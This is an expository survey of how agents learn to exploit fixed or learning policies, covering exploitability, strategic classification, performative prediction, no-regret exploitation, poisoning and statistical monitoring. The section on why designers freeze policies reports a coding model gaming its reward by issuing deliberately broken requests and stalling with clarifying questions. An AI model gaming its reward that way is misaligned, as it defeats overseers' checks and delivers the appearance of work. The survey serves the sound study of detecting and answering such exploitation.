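# How agents learn to exploit a deployed policy, and how designers detect and answer it

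## What it means to exploit a fixed policy

A policy is a rule that says what a system does in each situation. A person may write it by hand, as with a shop's formula for matching a rival's prices, or a program may learn it from data or from play. Game-playing programs, trading algorithms, credit scores and the automatic graders that mark the work of AI systems all use policies. The designer is whoever deploys the policy and may monitor or change it afterwards. The people, firms or programs that deal with the policy are agents, and together they make up its population.

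Many deployed policies are frozen, meaning that they no longer change while agents interact with them. The agents, however, can try different actions, see how the policy responds, and settle on whatever benefits them. Adaptation is any change in behaviour that an agent makes in response to the policy, whether or not it harms anyone. Much adaptation is harmless, and some agents may not adapt at all. The problem is agents who find a regularity in the policy and use it to benefit themselves while harming others.

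### Rock-paper-scissors, worked through

A game in which one player's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game) gives the cleanest definitions. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Let the winner gain a point, the loser lose one, and a draw count for nothing. Suppose a designer deploys a program that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, at random and without regard to what has gone before. Its opponent has three simple options:

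| Opponent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Mixing the three moves earns a weighted average of the last column, so no mix earns more than always playing paper. Always playing paper is the best response, the behaviour that earns an agent the most against a given policy. An opponent who has never seen the program's proportions can still discover this by trying each move for a few hundred games.

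The program could have avoided the loss by playing each move a third of the time, because every opponent then averages zero. If both players do this, neither can gain by switching alone, and a set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability is the distance between the two cases, that is, how much more a best-responding opponent earns against the policy than it would against an equilibrium policy:

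$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

Here $u(\pi', \pi)$ is what an opponent playing $\pi'$ earns against the policy $\pi$, and $v^*$ is what that opponent earns at equilibrium. The exploitability of the program above is therefore 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 points a game. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same definition. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially the same one, then sums the exploitability of both players. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) averages over the players instead, so published figures for the same pair of policies can differ by a factor of two.

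Suppose 10% of the program's opponents have found the paper trick and the other 90% play at random. A random player averages zero against any policy, so the program loses an average of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 points a game. That is 25 points in a thousand games, and luck alone typically moves a thousand-game total by about 26, so a designer who looks only at the average would have no reason to suspect anything. But a single paper player who has played a thousand games is up about 250 points, which is very hard to put down to luck. If everyone learned the trick, the program's average loss would grow tenfold.

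The paper player is also exposed. Scissors beats it every time, so its own exploitability is 1, four times that of the program it exploits. If the players also meet one another, some may switch to scissors to beat the paper players. A scissors player loses 0.25 a game to the program, so it comes out ahead only when more than one game in five is against a paper player. Past that point, rock starts to look attractive as an answer to scissors. A cascade is a chain like this, in which one agent's change causes others to change so that the effect spreads or grows. Whether one starts depends on who meets whom, which the program's exploitability does not measure.

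Real programs show the same gap between average and worst case. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) ran matches of 1,000 games between 43 programs from competitions of the early 2000s. For each program they computed the average result against the population and the loss to its worst opponent within it. A program named PHASENBOTT won by 232 points on average but lost by 112 to its worst opponent. Uniform random play averaged zero and lost almost nothing to any opponent, but it also won nothing from the weak programs. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither number is enough alone, and the results support this. A program can still do well on both measures, as the best entrant, GREENBERG, did by winning by 288 on average and losing by under 4 to its worst opponent.

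GREENBERG reacts to its opponent's past moves, but it may still count as a fixed policy, because a policy can respond to the history of play while its rule for responding stays the same. Reacting to that history makes GREENBERG harder to exploit than a program that plays its moves in fixed proportions, though exploiting it is still possible in principle.

The worst loss to any opponent in an existing population gives only a lower bound on exploitability. When Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs against each of the 43 separately, the average worst loss was 420 points, compared with 316 from the population alone. Exploitability also ignores how hard the exploit is to find. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that one clever line of play defeats with a program that always resigns, and both are maximally exploitable. The difficulty of finding the exploit matters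 a good deal to a designer with many players, because it affects whether one player in a thousand finds the weakness or nearly all of them do.

### Habits, written rules and joint exploits

The paper player exploits a habit of the program without breaking any rule, and the designer never meant the program to reward anything in particular. Other policies are meant to reward some quality. A credit score is meant to identify people who will repay, and a grader is meant to identify good work. An agent that exploits such a policy gets the reward without having the quality.

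Programs readily do this to written rules. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) cites a system that had to produce a sorted list and returned an empty one, which passes as sorted. A more recent case involves Composer, a coding model from the company Cursor that learns from rewards based on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the training process originally threw away any example in which the model made an invalid request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing a broken request on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team repaired the rule by counting broken requests as failures. In this case the deployed model is the agent, and the reward rule is the fixed policy it exploits.

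When a policy has a purpose, an agent can do better under it without exploiting it. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose card balance is low on the day of the statement. One applicant borrows from a friend to lower her balance for that day and returns the money the next. Another pays off the debt. The lender sees the same balance for both. The first applicant is gaming the policy, which means getting a better result without the quality it was meant to reward, while the second has improved by acquiring that quality. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) puts the distinction in causal terms. Gaming changes the prediction but not the underlying outcome, while improvement changes the outcome itself. Telling them apart requires answering the counterfactual question of what a person's outcome would have been if she had changed her features in this way.

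This test is hard to apply because the designer usually sees only the features. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) includes this limit in its model, where agents can game and improve at the same time and the classifier observes only what they report. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) credits the first formal model, which was simpler, to Hardt and colleagues in 2016. In that model, rejected agents could change their features at a cost but their true labels stayed fixed, so all adaptation was gaming by assumption.

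*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption and needs no prior list of which features are causes. It assumes instead that an agent who moves to new features has the same chance of being qualified as people who already had those features. Which changes count as manipulation then depends on the deployed classifier. This new assumption makes the mathematics easier, but the results depend heavily on it. It fails for the applicant with the helpful friend, because a low balance for one day doesn't improve the applicant's chance of repaying.

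Some exploits work only when several agents act together. Manheim describes electricity markets in which a known optimisation procedure sets production and prices. An owner of plants or power lines can legally schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron did. Suppose instead that no single owner is large enough to move the price, but four together are. None gains by acting alone, but all four gain if they schedule their outages for the same week. The pricing rule's exploitability, computed for one best-responding agent at a time, would be zero, so a designer who tested the rule only against single opponents, however capable, would judge it safe.

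### Where the subject sits among multi-agent failures

Manheim sorts the ways in which several optimising systems can go wrong together into five classes. His paper is conceptual, with definitions, toy models and examples, and doesn't measure how often each failure happens. Most of what follows belongs to the class he calls adversarial misalignment. In this class, a victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system, and the opponent, who has a better model of the victim, picks out the cases where the victim does badly. The paper player fits this description, as does the owner of the power plants, who knows the procedure and can plan around it.

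Cascades are mostly cases of accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate. In Manheim's example, two simple price-setting programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. No one was exploiting anyone, so a runaway effect is not in itself evidence of an exploiter.

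Input spoofing, in which an opponent feeds a victim false evidence or hides true evidence, partly overlaps with exploiting a fixed policy. Manheim defines it in terms of the victim's training data, and a fixed policy has stopped training. But a fixed policy may still take live information as input. For example, commenters on the Amazon episode suggested that a buyer could post false price quotes to get a discount from a badly built pricing program.

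The other two classes are less closely related to exploiting a fixed policy. In coordination failure, agents with compatible goals still clash, for instance by devoting so much to competing for a resource that they have little left for using it. In goal co-option, an opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can rewrite the victim's objective or intercept its output. This is a break-in, which doesn't require studying the policy's behaviour.

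Manheim says his list concentrates on failures between two parties, or among agents that are individually benign, and leaves out coordinated manipulation by several agents. The list therefore has no separate class for joint exploits, though he acknowledges that more agents may bring more specific kinds of failure.

### Why designers freeze policies

Designers have a good reason to freeze a policy rather than let it keep learning, even though freezing makes it easier to exploit. A test result applies to the version tested, and a system that keeps learning may acquire faults that the test never covered. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes it as standard practice in safety-critical systems to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining introduces no new problems.

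Medical regulation in the United States gives a legal example of a fixed policy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software, before they go on sale. In 2019 the FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* noted that the learning-based devices it had cleared so far were typically "locked". A locked algorithm gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. This definition is a little narrower than "frozen", since the rock-paper-scissors program is frozen but makes different moves in the same situation. A manufacturer that changes the algorithm in a way that significantly affects performance, safety or effectiveness must submit it for another review. In December 2024 Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were still locked.

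By contrast, Cursor releases a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, with mixed results. In a comparison with real users, the updated model's code edits survived 2.28% more often and drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But besides the broken requests, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Left uncorrected, this habit would have made editing rates fall steeply. The team runs a set of tests before each release, and caught this fault through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are a better check than a simulated test, because each attempt to cheat the reward becomes a bug report. This is a company's account of its own product, and it covers only the faults the company found.

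A frozen policy can perform worse over time even when nobody is exploiting it. The FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* describes data drift, in which a deployed model's inputs move away from those used in its development, for example because the mix of patients changes, which can lower its accuracy. Freezing also makes a policy easier to exploit, because an opponent that never changes is part of the environment, so learning to beat it becomes a single-agent problem.

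Designers can take a middle course between the two extremes. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes in advance which changes it plans, how it will develop and validate them, and what their impact will be. Once the agency has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Such a plan helps against an exploit only if it provides for one, and designers often don't foresee exploits.

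So a designer will often have sound reasons to deploy a frozen policy among agents that learn, and then needs evidence on three questions. The first is how agents learn to exploit the policy, and how much they can gain from how little information. The second is how to detect exploitation, given that an average can hide it completely and a monitor that compares new behaviour with a baseline (the record of normal behaviour) will sometimes raise a false alarm. The third is what response is acceptable when, as in the example, nine players in ten have only played at random and any change to the policy will affect them too.

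## Theory: what agents gain from a rule they can learn

### How freezing a policy simplifies the agent's problem

When an agent plays against another learner, a move that worked before may fail once the opponent has adjusted. Freezing the opponent's policy removes this difficulty. The usual model is a Markov game, in which players act over many steps. At each step the game is in some state $s$, the agent chooses an action $a$ and the policy chooses an action $b$. The state and the two actions determine the probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ of each next state $s'$ and the agent's reward $R(s,a,b)$.

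If the policy $\pi$ is frozen, the probability $\pi(b \mid s)$ that it chooses $b$ in state $s$ never changes. The agent can therefore average over the policy's actions:

$$T_\pi(s' \mid s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad R_\pi(s,a)=\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,R(s,a,b)$$

The policy's action no longer appears on the left-hand sides. The policy is now part of the rules that turn the agent's actions into new states and rewards, so the game has become a Markov decision process, the ordinary problem of one agent in a fixed environment. Standard reinforcement learning methods (learning by trial and error from rewards) apply directly. Gleave and colleagues, who use this reduction, point out that the agent usually can't calculate the two averages even if it knows the rules of the game, because it can't inspect the policy. It therefore has to learn from the results of playing.

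Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays whatever beats its opponent's previous move 60% of the time, and picks at random otherwise. The state is the opponent's previous move. An opponent who has just played rock should expect paper and play scissors, which earns 0.6 points on average. It should then expect rock and play paper, then expect scissors and play rock, and repeat the cycle. The program plays each move a third of the time against this opponent, so someone who only counted its moves would find no pattern. An agent has to track whatever the policy reacts to, and a policy is harder to learn when it reacts to something hidden.

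The best average reward in the single-agent problem, $V^*(\pi)$, is what a best response earns against the policy. The earlier formula for exploitability therefore becomes

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=V^*(\pi)-v^*$$

where $v^*$ is again what the opponent earns at equilibrium. The program above has an exploitability of 0.6. A learning agent's winnings give only a lower bound on this figure, and an agent that wins nothing has shown very little, since it may just be a poor learner.

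Even when a policy is fixed, the agents facing it can keep changing their behavior. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai et al., 2024) applies the same reduction to an attacking team that sees only part of the state, as drones with short-range sensors would, and faces a team with a fixed joint policy. The fixed team becomes part of the environment, but the attackers still have to coordinate with one another. Likewise, an agent in a large population faces a fixed policy alongside many other agents who are still learning.

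### Equilibrium play with two players and with more

In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can protect a frozen policy completely, at least in principle. Let $u_D$ be the designer's payoff. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} u_D(\pi,\pi')=\min_{\pi'}\max_{\pi} u_D(\pi,\pi')$$

The left side is what the designer can secure by revealing its policy first and letting the opponent respond. The right side is what the designer gets if the opponent has to go first. Since the two are equal, the designer loses nothing by revealing an equilibrium policy, and an opponent with unlimited time to study it still gets no more than $v^*$.

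This guarantee fails with a third player. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays one point to each of them. If all three toss fair coins, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose one player is the designer's program, fixed at fair coin tosses, while the other two learn. If one of them starts playing heads more often, the other does better by playing heads as well, and soon both always play heads. The program is then the odd one out half the time and loses an average of one point a game. The other two don't need to communicate for this to happen. No other policy would protect the designer, because the other two can both play whichever side the program chooses less often, which makes it the odd one out at least half the time.

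Shared interests cause a different problem. Suppose two cars meet at a narrow bridge. If one goes and one waits, the one that goes gets 2 and the one that waits gets 1. If both wait they get nothing, and if both go they crash and lose 10 each. A car that always waits is following an equilibrium policy, since waiting is the best reply to a driver who goes, but every other driver will learn to go first when they meet it. The equilibrium value $v^*$ isn't a single number in this game, because the other driver gets 2 in one equilibrium, 1 in another and about 0.15 in a third, where both choose at random. So the waiting car's exploitability depends on which equilibrium is used as the baseline. Gleave and colleagues restrict their study to zero-sum games for this sort of reason, noting that in driving even an optimal policy may be exploitable.

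Equilibria are also hard to find. Ma and colleagues note that training a program against copies of itself isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in finite time. With many players, computing one is at least as hard as the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast, general method for finding it. They conclude that policies deployed in multi-agent settings are exploitable. That is probably right for most of them, though the hardness result concerns the worst case and some games are easy to solve.

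### A threshold that people can reach

Lending, admissions and hiring are not zero-sum, because the designer and a qualified applicant both want the application to succeed. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model them as a game with two moves. First the designer publishes a classifier $f$, which accepts or rejects. Then each agent, whose true features are $x$, may present different features $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$, and chooses

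$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_y\,[\,f(y)-c(x,y)\,]$$

The designer wants $f(\Delta(x))$ to match the correct decision for the original $x$ as often as possible. All adaptation in this model is gaming.

Suppose the classifier accepts scores of 0.6 or more, which is also the true cut between qualified and unqualified applicants. Acceptance is worth 1 and raising a score costs 5 per unit. An increase of $d$ is worthwhile if $5d<1$, so anyone within 0.2 of the threshold will game it, and everyone with a true score of 0.4 or more passes (someone at exactly 0.4 is indifferent). If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lender wrongly accepts 20% of all applicants. It can correct this by raising the threshold to 0.8, which only applicants with true scores of 0.6 or more will reach. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example of the same correction, with a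 true cut of 50 and a published cut of 52, and notes that it forces qualified people to make extra effort.

The correction assumes that everyone games whenever they would benefit. Suppose that only 10% of applicants do, and the rest submit their true scores. With the threshold at 0.6, the lender wrongly accepts a tenth of those between 0.4 and 0.6, which is 2% of all applicants. With the threshold at 0.8, it wrongly rejects nine tenths of those between 0.6 and 0.8, which is 18%. In this example, raising the threshold improves accuracy only if more than half of the applicants are gaming, and a threshold in between, such as 0.7, is never more accurate than both. The correction may do better on real data. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using an assumed cost function for the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even with a small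 amount of gaming and sizeable errors in the assumed costs, and hybrids of the two often gave a good balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

How far the method extends depends on agents' costs of changing their features. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, nearly optimal learning algorithm for separable costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value attached to the new features and one attached to the old. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which parents can raise by buying more. According to *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), they also prove that the best classifier under separable costs is always a threshold. For general costs, even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on large problems.

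Hardt and colleagues argue that a designer can't rely on keeping the rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who is accepted. The single-agent reduction describes the same kind of learning from results. The designer may also not know what gaming costs the agents. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer publishes a new classifier each round and learns from the agents' responses. The paper compares the designer's results with those of the best single classifier in hindsight, taking into account that agents would have responded differently to that classifier.

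### When the response changes the data

The economist Robert Lucas described this problem in 1976, long before machine learning researchers took it up, when he criticised the models that governments used to forecast the effects of their policies. Forecasters estimated relations such as the one between inflation and unemployment from past data, and assumed that these would hold under a new policy. Lucas argued that the relations reflected what people expected and chose under the old policy, so changing the policy would change them too. He proposed modelling people's aims and constraints, which a new policy does not change, and deriving their behaviour from those. Hardt and colleagues' model fits this advice because it derives each applicant's response from a payoff and a cost.

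Often the designer doesn't know the payoffs and costs, and can only watch how the data change after each deployment. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the mathematics for this case. They write $\mathcal D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears when the designer deploys the model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining means fitting the next model to the data that the last one produced, with $\ell$ measuring the error:

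$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{z\sim \mathcal D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, which causes more defaults. Suppose the default rate averages $10+e\theta$ per cent when the bank predicts $\theta$ per cent. The best fit to the latest data is its average, so each prediction is 10 plus $e$ times the one before. If $e=0.5$ and the bank starts from 0, its predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, settling at 20, where the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing. If $e=1.2$, the predictions are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep rising until they reach the maximum of 100. In both cases the bank only fits its model correctly to recent data, and no borrower tries to exploit it.

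The general condition for retraining to settle down has three parts. The population must not be too sensitive: if two models differ by some amount, the data they produce may differ by at most $L$ times that amount, measured by how far one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. The loss must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data or the model. It must also be strongly convex, curving upwards everywhere by at least $\gamma$, which gives each dataset one clearly best model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most

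$$\rho=\frac{L\beta}{\gamma}$$

If $\rho<1$, the models converge to a single stable point, a model that retraining leaves unchanged. For the bank, with squared error, $\rho$ is the size of $e$. Convergence slows as $\rho$ approaches 1. Starting from 0, the bank needs 8 rounds of retraining to get within 0.1 of its stable point when $e=0.5$, and 28 when $e=0.8$.

Removing any of the three assumptions can break the result, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes in its survey of the field. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is a straight line instead of a curve, and retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, no matter how insensitive the population is. The result also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. This assumption matters a good deal for exploitation because it fails while a population is still discovering an exploit.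 If 10% of players know the trick this month and 40% know it next month, the data change even though the policy stays the same.

A stable model may not be the best one to deploy. Suppose all the lender's applicants are gaming, and the lender ignores how they respond and keeps refitting its threshold, in small steps, to data on who repaid. At a threshold of 0.6, everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 has moved to exactly 0.6. None of them is qualified, so the refitted threshold is slightly higher, and the applicants follow it. As the threshold rises, a growing share of the applicants who move to it are qualified. At 0.7, half of them are, so raising the threshold further no longer reduces the errors in the data. The lender stops there and wrongly accepts 10% of all applicants. If it had anticipated their response, it would have chosen 0.8 and made no errors.

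Perdomo and colleagues define the performative optimum as the model that performs best on the data its own deployment produces. In strategic classification, this is the Stackelberg equilibrium, the best choice for a player who moves first and anticipates the other player's response. They prove that stable points lie close to the optimum if the loss is strongly convex and the population's data is fairly insensitive to changes in the model. Counting errors at a hard threshold isn't a strongly convex loss, so their bound doesn't cover this lender.

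### What a designer can do when retraining fails to settle

Retraining on older data as well as the latest sometimes helps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that this converges for a broader class of problems. For example, suppose people act against a prediction, as drivers do when they avoid a forecast traffic jam. Let $e=-1.2$, and measure delays in minutes above or below normal. Ordinary retraining gives 10, −2, 12.4 and −4.9, with growing swings. Averaging the data from all rounds so far gives 10, 4, 4.4 and 4.48, approaching a stable 4.55. Averaging slows the bank's climb at $e=1.2$ but doesn't stop it, because there are no opposing swings to cancel out.

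*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives strong grounds for doubting that a cleverer method would always find a stable model. It proves that once $\rho$ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even if the loss is quadratic and the data shift in proportion to the parameters, as in the bank example but with many parameters. Like the hardness result for Nash equilibria, it concerns worst cases.

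Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, get around the difficulty by letting the designer choose at random among several models. They object that the older sensitivity assumption fails whenever people act on a cut-off. If a doctor treats every patient with a predicted risk of at least 50%, outcomes jump at 50%. If treatment always works and untreated patients always fall ill, ordinary retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and no single stable model exists. Suppose instead that the designer publishes 0.5 for half of the patients and 0.499 for the other half. The first half are treated and stay well, while the rest fall ill, so the best single prediction for the pooled data is 0.5 and the mixture is practically stable. Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture exists however the population responds.

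The mixture is stable because the model and the data no longer keep changing in response to each other, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate or prevent agents from gaining by them. In this example, each prediction is wrong by about half, and half the patients go without a treatment that would have worked.

Finding the mixture may also take a long time. The number of deployments needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and Farina and Perdomo prove that no method does much better when high accuracy is required and the population is of the hardest kind. They mention that a large social media platform might manage only a few dozen deployments a year. At that rate, a model with a thousand parameters could take decades.

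### Why continued learning is no escape

Letting a policy keep learning, instead of freezing it, does not rule out exploitation. A learning algorithm is itself a rule that turns the history of play into the next action, and an opponent who knows the rule can plan around it.

Much of the theory concerns no-regret algorithms. Over a long run, the amount by which such an algorithm's average reward falls short of the best single action in hindsight shrinks towards zero. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller whose buyer uses such an algorithm. In the paper's example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. No fixed price brings in more than 0.25 a round on average. The buyer's algorithm is mean-based, meaning that it nearly always picks the bid with the best running total. It keeps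 separate totals for each of the three values.

The seller gives the item away for the first half of the game and charges 1 for it in the second half. When the item is worth 1, the buyer always buys. When it is worth 0.5, the buyer gains 0.5 each time in the first half and loses 0.5 each time in the second, so the running total stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps overpaying. When it is worth 0.25, the earlier gains run out a third of the way through the second half, and the buyer stops. Over 1,200 rounds the seller earns 400, compared with 300 from the best fixed price. A more elaborate schedule earns almost all of the 600 that the item is worth to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this last result to several mean-based buyers at once. A designer who leaves a pricing or bidding algorithm to learn is in the same position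 as these buyers.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, move from auctions to games in general. They compare the exploiter's earnings with the Stackelberg value, which is what the exploiter would get by announcing a strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. Under mild assumptions, the exploiter can secure nearly this much against any no-regret learner. In zero-sum games it can get no more, so there a no-regret learner is about as safe as an equilibrium policy. The same cap applies if the learner has only two actions. With three actions the exploiter can sometimes do better, as in this simplified version of their game, where the exploiter's points come first in each cell:

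| Exploiter plays | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value of this game is 0. Suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, a mean-based learner settles on Left. By halfway, always playing Left would have earned the learner 5 points, Right 0 and Middle −500. Once the exploiter switches to Bottom, the total for Left drops below zero within a few rounds and the learner moves to Right, which gives the exploiter 2 points a round. The learner's best reply is now Middle, but the total for Middle takes the whole second half to recover from −500. The exploiter finishes with nearly 1,000 points and the learner with about zero. The learner has no regret in the technical sense, because no single action would have done better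 over the whole game.

Deng and colleagues show that exploiting a learner is a control problem. The state is the learner's running totals, one for each action, and the exploiter chooses its own actions to steer that state. This is close to the single-agent reduction for a frozen policy, except that the environment includes the learner's memory. They leave open how to compute the best plan in general, so an exploiter can't yet count on finding it.

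A stronger kind of learning removes the extra gain. A no-swap-regret algorithm ensures that, for each action it played, no other action would have done noticeably better over the same rounds. In the game above, Middle beats Right in almost every round where the learner plays Right, so a no-swap-regret algorithm would switch to Middle. Deng and colleagues prove that the exploiter gets no more than the Stackelberg value against such an algorithm. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse, that for any algorithm without this property, there is some game in which an exploiter can beat the Stackelberg value by a wide margin. Braverman and colleagues protect their buyer in a similar way, by also requiring that the buyer could not have done noticeably better by acting as if the item were worth less.

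*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that this protection can take a very long time to arrive, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. The protection also limits the exploiter only to the Stackelberg value, because a learner that always responds gives the exploiter the advantage of moving first. That value is never below what the exploiter would get in a Nash equilibrium and is often above it.

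*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that the side that updates much less often ends up as the leader and so has that advantage. A lender that changes its rule once a year leads, because applicants have time to adapt fully to each version. A lender that refits its rule every night follows, because it adapts to the applicants' slower-changing habits. Yet in the linear and logistic regression cases the paper examines, letting the agents lead sometimes reduced the risk for both sides. The result assumes that agents update at a fixed pace, but an agent that can choose its pace may slow down to become the leader.

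### Several learners at once

Several learners are sometimes harder to exploit than one, so results for one exploiter and one learner don't carry over directly to a population. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example in which an exploiter facing two no-regret learners gets less than the Stackelberg value. The learners' play need not settle into the Nash equilibrium on which the Stackelberg value is based. The exploiter can still secure a different benchmark, in which the learners' actions may be correlated.

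An attacker also has more possible targets when many agents are learning. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies games with a single equilibrium that many learning algorithms reach on their own. It proves that an attacker who falsifies the payoffs just one agent observes can make the whole group converge to a different point.

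In a simple example, two firms each choose how much to produce, with no production costs and a price of 12 minus their total output. Both learn to produce 4 and earn 16. An attacker then alters the profit figures the first firm sees, so that it learns to produce one unit less than its true best response. The second firm, whose figures are accurate, produces more in response. Output settles at about 2.7 and 4.7, and the second firm's profit rises to nearly 22 while the first firm's falls to about 12. Yao and colleagues design the false figures to match the true ones at these new output levels. The attacker has to lie only while the first firm is trying other quantities, so the average lie shrinks towards zero as play settles, and anyone checking the figures later would find little wrong.

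The attack needs a lot of access, since the attacker must see each action before altering the payoff that follows it. Algorithms that converge faster are easier to mislead because they stop experimenting sooner, and Yao and colleagues find that slowing the learning down makes the group more tolerant of false payoffs.

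## Theory and simulation: what a monitor can tell from behaviour

Agents may exploit a policy whether it is frozen or keeps learning, so the designer has to watch for exploitation. Often the designer can observe only behaviour, meaning who did what and who gained. The standard methods for detecting changes in such a record come from factory quality control and are between 70 and 100 years old.

### Checking one batch at a time

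Walter Shewhart's control chart is the simplest of these methods. The designer measures a quantity in successive batches, works out its mean and standard deviation under ordinary conditions, and sets a limit on each side of the mean. Any batch outside the limits raises an alarm. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives three standard deviations as the usual distance from the mean. If the noise is normally distributed, a batch falls above the upper limit by chance with probability 0.00135, and outside either limit with probability 0.0027.

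The rock-paper-scissors program that plays rock half the time loses an average of 0.025 points a game when 10% of its opponents always play paper. The result of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.816. For the loss to reach three standard errors (the standard deviation of an average), the number of games $n$ must satisfy

$$3\times\frac{0.816}{\sqrt{n}}=0.025, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx 9{,}600$$

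Even then, the chance of an alarm is only about one in two, because the expected loss equals the limit. One paper player gains an average of 0.25 per game, ten times the expected loss per game, so the same calculation on that player's record alone gives about 96 games. Over 96 games, luck typically moves a random player's total by 8 points. The limit is three times that, or 24 points, which is also what the paper player wins on average.

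Averaging over all players and checking each player separately can give very different results from the same data. Suppose 100 players play 96 games each, and ten of them always play paper. The average over all 9,600 games has about an even chance of raising an alarm. Checked separately, each of the ten has an even chance of being flagged, so the designer should expect to flag five of them and is almost certain to flag at least one. If only one player in a hundred always played paper, the designer would need 960,000 games to have an even chance of detecting it from the average, but still only 96 games from that player's own record.

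These figures assume that the noise is roughly normal and the games are independent. In a NIST example with skewed noise, a rare event happens 0.8 times per batch on average, and the count exceeds the three-standard-deviation limit by chance with probability 0.009. A designer who charts how many unusually large wins each player has could easily be in this position, and would get about seven times as many false alarms as expected under normal noise.

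### The price of checking everyone

Checking players individually also creates more chances for error. If a designer checks 1,000 innocent players against an upper limit of three standard errors, an average of about 1.35 will exceed it by luck. Checking every week produces about 70 false alarms a year.

The chance that an alarm is correct depends on how many players are exploiting the program. If one paper player joins the thousand innocent players, a check produces on average 0.5 correct alarms and 1.35 false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged players are innocent. If 100 players in 1,000 are exploiting the program, about 50 alarms are correct and about 1.2 are false. The designer doesn't know in advance which case applies, and a false alarm does more harm if the response is a ban than if it is a closer look.

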